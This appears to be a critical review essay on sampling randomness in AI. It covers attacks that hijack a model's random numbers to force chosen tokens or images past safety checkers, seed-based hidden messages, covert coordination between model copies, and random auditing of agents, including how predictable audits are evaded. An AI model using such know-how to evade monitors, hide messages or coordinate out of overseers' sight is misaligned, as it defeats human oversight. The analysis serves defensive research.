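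Irregular advises developers to replace any password that a model may have written. In future, it would rather they block or override such passwords with technical controls than rely on written instructions to the agent. This is sensible, given how much the choice between "generate" and "suggest" mattered. Gemini 3 Pro told users not to rely on its password because the text had passed through servers. Irregular considers this a misstatement of the risk, since the main weakness is that others can guess the password. The warning has some merit, though, because even a strong password may remain in the provider's records if it appears in the conversation. A script that generates the password and writes it straight into the configuration file, without displaying it to the model, addresses both the guessing and the exposure.

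## Experiments that steer outputs by controlling the random numbers

A model's uneven probabilities can weaken a password even when the random numbers used to generate it are sound. Several research groups have instead left the model unchanged and tampered with the random numbers. Later papers on language models build on work on image classifiers.

### Falsified robustness certificates

In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, Pranav Dahiya, Ilia Shumailov and Ross Anderson attacked a safety check called randomised smoothing. A small, deliberate change to an image can often fool a classifier, and randomised smoothing estimates how large a change an answer can withstand. The program adds bell-shaped random noise to the image thousands of times and counts how often the classifier gives each answer. If the commonest answer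 has a share p₁ and the next commonest p₂, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the spread of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. No change smaller than R should alter the answer. With σ = 0.25 and only two possible answers, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32, and 99% gives 0.58.

The formula holds only if the noise is bell-shaped. Dahiya and colleagues altered PCG64, NumPy's default generator, to make the noise lopsided or too tightly bunched. Their most effective version changed at most one bit in each 64-bit number, and at its strongest setting it made every noise value positive. In a test on 500 small photographs, the most inflated certified radius was 81 times too large, probably because the correctly computed radius for that image was close to zero. Of the images compared, 28% got a radius at least 1.5 times the correctly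 computed one, and 24% got a radius that was too small. Earlier work on a different set of images found that an attacker had a 17% chance of fooling the classifier when the change could be 1.5 times the correctly computed radius, and a 53% chance at twice that radius.

The claim that the altered generators passed NIST's tests needs qualifying. The version that produced the factor of 81 failed the frequency test, which compares the numbers of ones and zeros, on all 1,000 streams of a million bits. Two subtler versions, with maximum errors of a factor of 18 and a factor of 6, passed that test on about 30% of the streams, where NIST expects at least 98%. They escaped detection only on streams of up to about 100,000 bits. NIST recommends a minimum of only 100 bits for the tests that detected them, so someone who followed the guidance could easily miss them. Checking whether 5,000 noise values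 followed the bell curve exposed the factor-of-18 version but not the factor-of-6 version.

In one row of the results, the unaltered Mersenne Twister also failed the frequency test on every stream. This looks wrong, because its ones and zeros are well balanced. A formatting error in the test data is a more likely explanation than a bias in the generator.

These generators are much cruder than the theoretical ones whose output passes every feasible test of randomness. They still caused damage without any information about the image or the classifier, because the attackers only had to push the noise in a consistent direction. Making a language model write particular words takes more than a consistent push.

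### SeedHijack

*Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) applied the idea to language models. Its attack, SeedHijack, assumes that a supply-chain attack has already succeeded, so the attacker's code runs inside the inference program and can read its memory. The attacker needs the token probabilities at each step, after the temperature and filters are applied, but not the model's weights or training data.

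The attacker's code uses those probabilities to work out which random numbers would select the token the attacker wants, then returns one of them. In the earlier file report example, any number from 0.6 up to 0.9 makes the agent write "unsafe".

The main test used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. You et al. chose 20 prompts covering news, code, dialogue and fiction, and ran each with three seeds under nine combinations of temperature and top-p filter, for 540 trials. In each trial they picked a string of tokens in advance and counted a success only if the model produced that exact string. The attack succeeded 538 times. In the two failures, the target token had a probability below 10⁻⁷, so its interval was too narrow for the program's 32-bit arithmetic to hit. They then tested four models further trained to follow instructions or to reason, two from the Qwen family and two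 from DeepSeek, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The attack succeeded in all 180 trials on each model.

Under inverse transform sampling, whoever sets the random number also picks the token, so these success rates were almost guaranteed and are less informative than they look. The experiment does confirm that the code works and that rounding rarely interferes.

You et al. overstate their result when they conclude that alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests among other things, provides "zero defense". They targeted only tokens with a probability above about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. A top-p filter also removes unlikely tokens, so no random number can select them. If training makes a harmful word unlikely enough for the filter to remove it, training does limit this attacker. With the strictest filter, the attack still worked in 179 of 180 trials on GPT-2, so nearly all of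 its targets there were presumably tokens that the filter had kept. They do not report what the target strings said, so the 720 successes on trained models don't establish that any model wrote something it would normally have refused.

The attack is also specific to one kind of sampler. Under Gumbel-max sampling, the attacker would have to set a batch of numbers for each token. That seems possible in principle, but the team did not try it, and its experiments used Hugging Face's Transformers library. The team nevertheless lists vLLM as vulnerable.

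### Replacing the draw or replacing the token

SeedHijack replaces the numbers a random number generator produces, so despite its name, it does not depend on finding or choosing a seed. It would work equally well against a cryptographically secure generator, as You et al. acknowledge. They stress that 624 consecutive outputs of the Mersenne Twister reveal its whole internal state, which is true, but the attack does not require predicting the generator's output. In the experiments, the team read the generator's state directly from the program's memory, whereas an outsider who sees only text may learn less than one bit per token. SeedHijack therefore shows that an attacker can replace random numbers, but not that anyone can predict a model's words from outside.

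An attacker with this much access could arguably skip the random numbers and overwrite the chosen token, because the attack code already runs inside the program, reads the probabilities and has a target token. A random number generator does not normally receive the probabilities, so the attacker has to tamper with more than the generator.

The SeedHijack paper argues that its attack is "more covert than direct output tampering" because it leaves the weights, the model's scores and the token probabilities unchanged, and so evades checks on any of these. But overwriting the chosen token also leaves them unchanged. The paper also claims that the attack evades perplexity monitoring, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. Whether it does depends on which tokens the attacker forces. Five forced tokens that each had a probability of 1 in 1,000 make a passage with a probability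 of 10⁻¹⁵, and a monitor that recomputed the probabilities would almost certainly detect it. Forcing likely tokens would be much harder to notice but gives the attacker less control. The paper supports its claim that the attack is undetectable only by argument, and reports no experiment with a detector.

SeedHijack is still stealthier than overwriting tokens if the program logs each random number with the token it selected. An overwritten token would not match its logged number, but SeedHijack's tokens do, so a reviewer who replayed the log would find nothing wrong. This advantage disappears if the reviewer can recompute the numbers from a trusted seed. An implant confined to the generator, like the one in the smoothing experiment, might be harder to find than either, but its author couldn't target particular words without the token probabilities.

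### The quantum generator

You et al. defended against the attack by replacing the software generator with a plug-in card that produces numbers by measuring quantum fluctuations in light. Physics gives no way to compute these measurements in advance. In a separate set of 100 trials, the attack succeeded every time with the software generator and never with the quantum numbers.

The median time per token rose by only 0.6%, from 12.58 to 12.65 milliseconds, and the mean rose by 3.1%. The slowest tokens were delayed much more, with the 95th percentile up 59.4% to 21.30 milliseconds. The authors attribute this to pauses while the computer fetches stored data. They expect that locking the data in memory would remove the pauses, but they report no test of this.

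Storing the random numbers in a file weakens the argument for quantum hardware. The authors reject secure software generators because an attacker who can replace or intercept the generator's code can return chosen values, however strong the algorithm is. But they generated 50 million numbers with the quantum card beforehand, saved them to disk in a 400-megabyte file, and used ordinary software to read one for each token. An attacker inside the program could intercept that read in the same way. Anyone able to open the file could also predict the coming draws, which quantum measurement was supposed to prevent.

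You and colleagues reply to the general worry by saying that the card has its own trust boundary, so tampering with it requires access to the hardware or its driver. This helps protect the numbers while the card is producing them, but not on their way from the disk to the sampler. The paper's proof of security has the same gap, because it assumes that the numbers are independent of everything the attacker knows. That assumption is plausible at the moment of measurement but false for an attacker who has read the file.

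The result was probably 0 out of 100 simply because the attacker's code was still attached to the old random number function, which the sampler no longer called. Any other source that the attacker had not tampered with, including the operating system's secure generator, should also have worked, but the team did not include one for comparison.

If the random numbers are not manipulated, the target still appears with the probability the model assigns it. The paper's appendix gives this probability as the expected success rate, but its main text gives one divided by the vocabulary size, which is correct only if every token is equally likely. In the file report example, the attacker would still get "unsafe" 30% of the time. Longer targets are far less likely, so their absence from 100 trials is unsurprising.

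The authors suggest monitoring the quantum numbers with statistical tests, but the theory of backdoored generators implies that such tests could not distinguish the card's output from that of a good software generator substituted for it. Their own test for evenness, on a million numbers, gave a p-value above 0.99. Truly random numbers look that even in only about 1 in 100 tests, so the result is slightly odd rather than strong evidence of randomness.

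### Images from chosen noise

The same group found a stronger version of the effect in image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. With some samplers, the starting noise is the only random input, so the noise and the prompt determine the picture.

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the noise in three versions of the open model Stable Diffusion and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical pictures. When the attacker knew the prompt, all 100 trials on each model scored 1.00. Ordinary repeats scored about 0.18 on the two older versions and 0.40 on the newest. When the attacker did not know the prompt, similarity was 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 with the paper's defence in place. The noise evidently still influenced the picture, but these results fall far short of the paper's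 claim that control is independent of the prompt.

One variant fixes the generator's seed without changing its algorithm, so it selects the random numbers through the seed rather than replacing each one. It also scored 1.00 with samplers that add fresh noise at every step, because the seed determines that noise too.

The attack got prohibited images past Stable Diffusion's safety checker in 98% to 100% of cases. An attacker who knows the prompt can generate images beforehand and keep one that the checker fails to flag, so this figure partly measures the success of that search. The paper also reports cosine distances of 2.2 and 2.6 between the images and their prompts. Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so the measure must differ from its description.

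The defence again used quantum random numbers, this time passing the noise directly to the model so that the compromised function never ran. In *DiffusionHijack*, the group concedes that the operating system's entropy pool and the random number instructions built into processors also resist these attacks, and would cost almost nothing. The paper still ranks dedicated quantum hardware higher, but given these alternatives it is hard to argue that the defence has to be quantum.

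### A watermark score that should not have changed

The group's third paper concerns watermarks that visibly shift a model's probabilities, unlike the undetectable kind. At each step, a keyed function divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the software raises the scores of green tokens. A detector with the key counts the green tokens and computes

z = (g − γ) × √n / √(γ(1 − γ))

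where g is the green share of the text, γ is the share expected by chance and n is the number of tokens. With γ = 0.5, a 2,000-token text that is 75% green scores about 22.

*Blind PRNG Hijacking* (You, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to insert favoured words, such as brand names, while keeping the watermark intact. They argue that the attacker's word list is independent of the green list, so favouring those words should leave the watermark score unchanged on average. In their headline result, however, the score rose by a factor of up to 2.42, from 22.99 to 55.61.

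Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating two attacks as one. The 2.42-fold rise occurred when the attacker knew the watermark key and favoured only words on the green list at that moment, which deliberately breaks the independence. An attacker without the key got 26.29, or 1.14 times the original score, which is much closer to the prediction. But at the two weakest watermark settings, the attacker without the key raised the score more than threefold, which the argument from independence does not explain.

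The reported numbers also conflict with one another. A text of 2,000 tokens cannot score above 44.7 even if every token is green, so 55.61 is impossible at the stated length. Pooling the three test prompts would raise the ceiling to 77.5, but the paper gives the green share under attack as 78.9%, which corresponds to a score of about 26 for one text or 45 for all three. Elsewhere the paper reports a score of 25.55 and a rise of only 1.17 times for the same attack, which fits the green share far better. For the attacker without the key, the ratio of the new score to the old is 0.125 in one passage and 1.143 in a table. With the quantum defence, the paper reports a score of +21.65 alongside a green share of 46%, which should produce a negative score.

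The attack in *Blind PRNG Hijacking* also exceeds its stated limits. The attacker is supposed to control only the random numbers, but the procedure multiplies the probabilities of the favoured words before the draw, by ten in the main test. Switching to a quantum generator would not by itself prevent this change to the probabilities. The favoured words grew from 22% of the text to about 60%, and none of six statistical detectors detected the attack. That result is worth following up, but the 2.42 figure is too doubtful to measure the threat.

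### What an attacker can get by choosing seeds

An attacker who can only choose the seed has much less control, because they can only select outputs that the model would sometimes produce anyway. If an output has probability p, the chance that at least one of k seeds produces it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The five-token passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, which SeedHijack could force at the first attempt, would take about 10¹⁵ tries on average. If the software accepts only 32-bit seeds, the chance that any of them produces the passage is roughly 1 in 230,000.

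Someone who controls the random numbers can therefore do only as much harm as the model's rare outputs allow. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and another model judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or complied. At temperature 1, the verdict changed at least once across five seeds for 13% to 24% of the requests, depending on the model.

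Rounding differences and inconsistent judging, rather than the seeds, caused some of those changes. Because of them, the verdict changed for 5% to 12% of the requests even at temperature zero, where the sampler makes no random draws. Many of the unstable requests were also borderline. Larsen found that, on one model, 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, but none of those about self-harm were.

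An attacker could try far more than five seeds. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without trying to trick them. They compared a single greedy answer with 10,000 random samples at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
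|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. At this scale, if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was well below that, at least on Olmo's answers. The large gaps between models suggest that the choice of model can matter more to an attacker who chooses seeds than a few thousand extra tries.

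*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) derives a rule for how such figures grow. It assumes that each request has its own fixed chance of producing a harmful answer, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After a large number N of tries, the share of requests that have not produced a harmful answer is roughly proportional to N^(−α). A small α means that many requests have a chance very close to zero. If α is 0.5, 100 times as many tries cuts the remaining share to about a tenth of its previous value.

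Someone who wants a harmful answer for their own use gains little from this, because they can ask again. To use a seed against someone else, the attacker must know the prompt in advance, have a copy of the model or some other way to try seeds, and rely on the server to reproduce the result. A small change in the prompt can make the search result useless, since Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

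### Rare behaviour in frontier models

The evidence from larger models covers how often rare behaviour occurs, but not what happens when someone controls the random numbers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, estimated each request's chance of producing a particular harmful output from Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They found that the highest chances in a set of requests rise predictably as the set grows. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. Even when no single request reliably produced the output, it became likely to appear at least once over enough requests.

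OpenAI has made similar forecasts for its own products. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had a new model write the next reply in past conversations and used the results to estimate how often it would misbehave after release. In a related study, OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to predict rates of undesirable behaviour in its products. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the predictions were within about a factor of eleven.

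These rates are averages over many conversations, but an attacker choosing seeds needs the probability for one particular prompt. A behaviour seen in 1 reply in 100,000 could have that probability on every prompt, or it could occur 10% of the time on 1 prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. Finding a seed that produces it would take about 100,000 tries in the first case and about ten in the second, provided the attacker had one of the vulnerable prompts.

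*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) examines rare, excessively long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study varied the prompt and used greedy decoding throughout, so it doesn't show how seeds affect outputs.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that controls the random numbers of a frontier model or a full agent. The largest models tested in SeedHijack had 7 billion parameters, and You and colleagues note that the sharper probabilities of models above 70 billion might affect their method. The watermark tests used models of similar size, and none of these experiments let a model use tools. Jones and colleagues came closest to testing an agent's decisions by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. They caution that such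 answers may not match what a model does in open-ended situations.

Using a larger model would not by itself stop an attacker who can replace the random numbers, because the sampler turns them into tokens the same way at any model size. An agent could be easier to harm than a chatbot, since one forced token in a command may take effect before anyone reads it. But an agent could also be harder to steer, because most tokens in a command have few plausible alternatives and the agent may notice and correct an odd result.

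## Shared seeds and coordination between model instances

Operators often run several instances of one model in separate conversations and rely on them to act independently. One instance may review code that another wrote, or an operator may take the majority answer from five instances. If their samplers start from the same seed, this independence could fail in two ways. The seed could carry a message that someone later recovers from the text, or the shared random numbers could lead the instances to make matching choices without any message.

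### A message in the seed

*Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a seed can carry a message. The sender uses a 32-bit value as the seed and lets the model write as usual, and the receiver recovers the value from the text alone. Each token is consistent with only some of the possible seeds, so after enough tokens only one seed fits.

The sender doesn't change the model, the sampler or the probabilities, so if the value itself looks random, the text is statistically the same as ordinary output. Simmons described subliminal channels with this property in the 1980s.

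When the receiver knew the prompt, its accuracy reached 100% within 300 tokens for some models and kinds of text. But across 750 texts of up to 500 tokens from six open models, it found the right seed 84.5% of the time. The rate was 97% for English news stories but only 57% for computer programs, where many tokens are almost certain in advance and so rule out few seeds.

When the receiver didn't know the prompt, recovery almost never worked at 100 tokens, but for most models and kinds of text it reached 100% by 600 to 800 tokens. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the temperature that had worked best, 1.1, and exclude texts shorter than the length in question. In a related test that kept the shorter texts, the success rate was 66% to 74% at temperature 1.1, 42% to 46% at 0.7 and zero at 0.1. On programs, recovery failed at every length for two of the six models.

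The channel works only if the sender can set the seed and the receiver has the same model, its sampling settings, and the exact text it produced. The study did not test paraphrased or shortened text. The seed space must also be small enough to search completely. Searching all 32-bit seeds took about 12 seconds on one data-centre GPU, but at that speed, trying every 64-bit seed would take about 1,600 years.

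The last condition matters most for agents. An agent normally doesn't see or set its seed, because the software around the model handles it. The published channel therefore needs a human operator who picks the seeds, or a compromised server. An operator who wants to send a secret message usually has easier ways to do it, and 32 bits hold only four characters of plain text. An intruder on a server might find the channel more useful, because recomputing the answer from the logged seed would give a match. All the evidence comes from the laboratory, and Mächtle and colleagues report no case of anyone using the channel in a deployed system.

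The cryptographic cases left open whether text reveals enough to work back to the generator. The study shows that it does if the seed is short and the reader has the model. A page of published output may reveal a 32-bit seed, and hiding the prompt will not prevent this, so operators should not rely on such a seed staying secret. The main experiments used llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, which has a running-total sampler. Mächtle and colleagues state that they also confirmed the approach for the kind of sampler vLLM uses, but they give no figures.

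### A common signal in the game of chicken

In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed how players who cannot communicate may do better if they share a source of randomness. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to dare or give way. In the table, driver A's payoff comes first.

| | B gives way | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
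| **A dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the drivers randomise separately, it is stable for each to dare one time in three. Daring then gives an average of 7 × 2/3, or about 4.67, and giving way gives 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3, which is also about 4.67, so neither driver can gain by changing. But in one game out of nine, both dare and get nothing.

Now suppose that a third party draws one of three equally likely cards and tells each driver only their own instruction. On one card, both drivers give way. On each of the other two, a different driver dares and the other gives way. A driver told to dare knows that the other was told to give way, so obeying yields 7 and disobeying yields 6. A driver told to give way knows that the other is equally likely to have been given either instruction, so obeying yields 4 on average and disobeying yields 3.5. Neither driver has a reason to disobey if the other obeys, so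 they never collide, and each averages 5. Aumann called this a correlated equilibrium. If the third party draws the "both give way" card half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, the average rises to 5.25.

A common seed is a poor substitute for the cards. If both drivers could read the seed, each would know the other's instruction, and a driver who saw that both were supposed to give way would dare instead. They could still take turns at daring, but each would average only 4.5, less than by randomising independently. If neither driver can read the seed but identical samplers apply it to identical prompts, both drivers always make the same choice. With the one-in-three chance of daring, they collide in a third of games and average only 4.

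Those calculations assume that each driver cares only about their own payoff. Copies of one model might instead share a goal. They would then have no reason to disobey the signal, but they also wouldn't need it in this game, because the total payoff is highest when both give way. Common random numbers would be more useful to them when several options are equally good and all the copies have to pick the same one. The numbers could also help the copies divide up a task, but only if each copy had a different role that turned the same draw into a different action.

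### How closely shared random numbers align choices

Two instances with the same probabilities and the same draw pick the same token. Real instances usually have different conversations, and so different probabilities. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, work out how often they can still match. They measure the gap between two sets of probabilities p and q by the total variation distance:

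D = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

D is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no possible outcome in common. Even parties who communicate freely cannot match more often than 1 − D, if each must keep to its own probabilities. With shared random numbers and no communication, Gumbel-max sampling guarantees a match at least this often:

(1 − D) / (1 + D)

No method can guarantee more for every pair of distributions. If there are only two options, Gumbel-max does as well as free communication.

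In the file report from earlier, one instance gives "safe", "unsafe" and "unknown" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose another instance, after a slightly different conversation, gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so D is 0.1. With separate random numbers, the two agree 41% of the time. With shared numbers, they agree 87% of the time under Gumbel-max sampling and 80% under the running-total method, where the maximum possible for any method is 90%.

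Daliri and colleagues tested this on real models by taking pairs of next-token probabilities from the 27-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma and sampling each pair 20,000 times. Gumbel-max often came close to the ceiling. They developed their method for a benign use, speculative decoding, where it keeps the large model's output the same whichever small model drafts the tokens.

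A high match rate for one token doesn't carry over to a long answer. If two instances matched 87% of the time at every step, they would write the same 20 tokens only about 6% of the time, and after the first mismatch they would be continuing different texts. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) measured how sharing random numbers affects whole answers. They gave different models the same random numbers to make comparisons fairer, then had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers to 500 questions. Compared with using separate random numbers, one compressed version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied with the original 24% more often and with two other compressed versions 11% and 15% more often. When the models were very different, sharing the numbers produced essentially no correlation between their scores on standard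 tests.

A shared seed mainly affects instances that are already nearly identical and doing nearly the same task. Instances can share a seed by accident, for example when an operator starts several vLLM servers with the default seed of 0. If five new servers each received the same question first, a majority vote could amount to one answer counted five times. This correlation should weaken quickly in ordinary use, because each server handles different requests and so reaches a different point in its random sequence.

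### Correlated errors without a common seed

Giving each instance its own secret seed would make their draws independent, but the instances would still have the same weights and therefore similar probabilities. Whether they share a seed matters most when the model is undecided. If a model gets a question wrong 90% of the time, two copies are both wrong 81% of the time with separate seeds and 90% with a common seed. If the model is wrong half the time, the figures are 25% and 50%.

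Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies go wrong together. They ran four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters several times each on questions with two possible answers. Between separate runs of the same model, the correlation of errors, ρ, averaged 0.68, compared with 0.40 between different models. They convert such figures into an effective number of independent forecasters:

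N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.68, ten copies of a model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even a thousand copies would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5. Ten forecasters from different models, at a correlation of 0.40, are equivalent to about 2.2.

More randomness in the sampling helped up to a point. Raising the temperature of one Llama model from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and hardly changed accuracy. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 70% to 62%. In the open Tulu 3 models, training on preferred answers raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, where models trained on similar text are likely to share mistakes, so the correlation may be lower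 on other subjects.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. These figures are not comparable with those of Begin and colleagues, and they probably exaggerate the similarity, because the study defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Three forecasters who always gave answers near 50%, for unrelated reasons, would also have strongly correlated errors. The study also reports signs that some of the outcomes were in the models' training data.

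Different models can give similar answers even when there is no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that when 25 models answered open-ended requests, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, the answers supposedly formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

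Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated that example with 15 newer models and found one dominant answer and many rarer ones, rather than two clusters. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Two of these answers picked at random would both mention a river about 65% of the time, even though they share no seed and often come from models with different weights.

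Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They object that the original study counted two answers as converging when a similarity score passed 0.8, although 20% to 32% of answers expressing different ideas also passed it. The original study also did not collect human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish a general "hivemind", but they don't claim to have disproved one. Their criticism does not refute the river result, and a single obvious answer can be enough for coordination.

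### Matching games between models

People who have to match a stranger's choice without talking often pick an option that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. When the choice is a number from 1 to 100, for example, many pick 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions of this kind that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

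When told only to pick an answer, the models gave matching answers more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where cultural knowledge helped more. Models from the same family matched more often than a mixed group. Longer reasoning did not help, and it sometimes led a model to argue elaborately for the first option in a randomly ordered list.

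Even identical weights do not guarantee success when the players have different roles. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it. Alice can signal without penalty by leaving a light on or off, or she can take a 5-point penalty to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Because the players have not agreed on what the light means, Alice's sensible choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees a net score of 5.

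Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, so two copies of it coordinated well. It coordinated poorly with GPT-5.2, which in one game treated "on" as the natural signal for dog. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast also failed often when paired with themselves, in seven of the nine games in the study.

The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information. When told, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. It acted as if a copy would share its idea of the natural signal, but that idea was not consistent. Newer models show no clear trend. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2.

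A shared written rule helped more than shared weights. When Hayler and colleagues added a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of the nine games, and GPT-5.2 in five. Operators often give every instance the same standing instructions, which may also align the instances' behaviour, whatever seeds they use.

According to *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), Hayler and colleagues found that agents coordinate well with copies of their own model. That fits Gemini 3 Pro in the animal game but not the other two models. The paper makes a sounder objection to the earlier research as a whole, that it tests whether agents can coordinate when someone sets them up to do so, not whether they would do so unprompted. Research on covert communication, including *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026), has found that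 some models can pass signals to isolated copies of themselves in ordinary text, but that this ability varies widely between models.

These games also don't measure the effect of a shared seed, because none of them compares copies that share random numbers with copies that don't. Corvelo Benz and colleagues made that comparison, but for different models and versions answering questions, not for copies of one agent trying to coordinate. So far, the measured risk to a panel of identical reviewers comes mainly from their shared weights and training, and separate seeds would not remove it.

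## Random selection in monitoring and audits

Reviewers can rarely check everything. An operator may instead review a random sample of an agent's actions, much as tax offices audit a sample of returns and election officials audit a sample of ballots. A small sample can deter misconduct even in unreviewed cases, but only if nobody can predict which cases will be selected.

### Why inspectors choose at random

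Game theorists took up the problem during the Cold War. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who may make only a fixed number of inspections, whether of items from an assembly line or of seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field that grew from such work and now covers auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

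The basic calculation is short. Suppose that a violation gains 1 if nobody checks it and costs the violator 9 if someone does. If the inspector checks each case with probability p, the violator can expect

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

Random checks remove the incentive to break a rule when the probability of checking each case is at least G/(G + R), where G is the gain from an uncaught violation and R is the loss if caught. If R is nine times G, checking one case in ten makes the expected gain from a violation zero, and checking more often makes it negative. An inspector who can check only one case in twenty needs a penalty of 19 times the gain.

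The p in the formula is the chance of a check as the violator sees it. For a violator who can predict the draw, p is 0 in nine cases out of ten and 1 in the other. They can violate in those nine cases and comply in the other, gaining 9, compared with 10 if there were no inspector. Checking every tenth case fails in the same way once the violator notices the pattern.

Partial knowledge of which cases will be checked also weakens an audit. If a leak reveals that half of the cases have a 5% chance of a check and the other half 15%, the average is still 10%, but each violation in the 5% half is now worth 0.5.

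The calculation assumes that every check finds the violation, that the penalty follows, and that the violator weighs gains against losses. The last assumption fits a company or a person directing an agent fairly well. It is less clear what would count as a loss of 9 to the agent itself. An operator can retrain it or shut it down, but whether this deters the agent depends on what it is trying to achieve. Finding out what the agent has been doing is therefore a safer reason to sample its actions than deterring it.

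### Fixed quotas and announced rates

In Dresher's game, the inspected party can see each inspection and count how many are left, so a quota of inspections is weak if every day is equally likely to be chosen. With the same payoffs, suppose the inspector has one inspection to use over ten days, and the violator wants to violate once. If the inspector picks the day with equal probability, the violator can wait for the inspection and act the next day. This works unless the inspection falls on the last day, so the violator's expected gain is 0.9.

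von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a general version of the game, in which the violator may strike several times for different rewards. With one inspection, the best plan holds it back for the last day more often than chance would. Applied to this example, his formulas give each of the first nine days a probability of 1/19 and the last day 10/19. The violator then expects 9/19, or about 0.47, whether striking on the first day or waiting for the inspection to pass.

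An inspector who makes a fresh one-in-ten draw every day does better still, bringing the expected gain down to zero, because seeing one inspection reveals nothing about the next. The average is still one inspection in ten days, but the workload is uneven, with no inspections in about 35% of ten-day periods and two or more in some others. For an operator of agents, the difference matters if an agent can tell when someone has reviewed it. Under a fixed daily quota, the agent then goes unchecked for the rest of the day once the reviewers have used up their checks. A quota does no harm if the reviewers work afterwards from a complete log.

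The inspector's plan doesn't depend on how many violations the other side intends or has already committed. Von Stengel considers this the central feature of his model, because in practice an inspector rarely learns what happened on days without an inspection.

The inspector can also announce the inspection rate in advance and commit to it. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" or similar device that determines, with a probability anyone can verify, whether an inspection takes place. The inspected party knows the odds but has to act before seeing the result. Without this commitment, an inspector who expected good behaviour would be tempted to save the inspection for later, and the inspected party, knowing this, would sometimes cheat. The device prevents the inspector from saving inspections for later, so the inspected party complies for as long as inspections remain.

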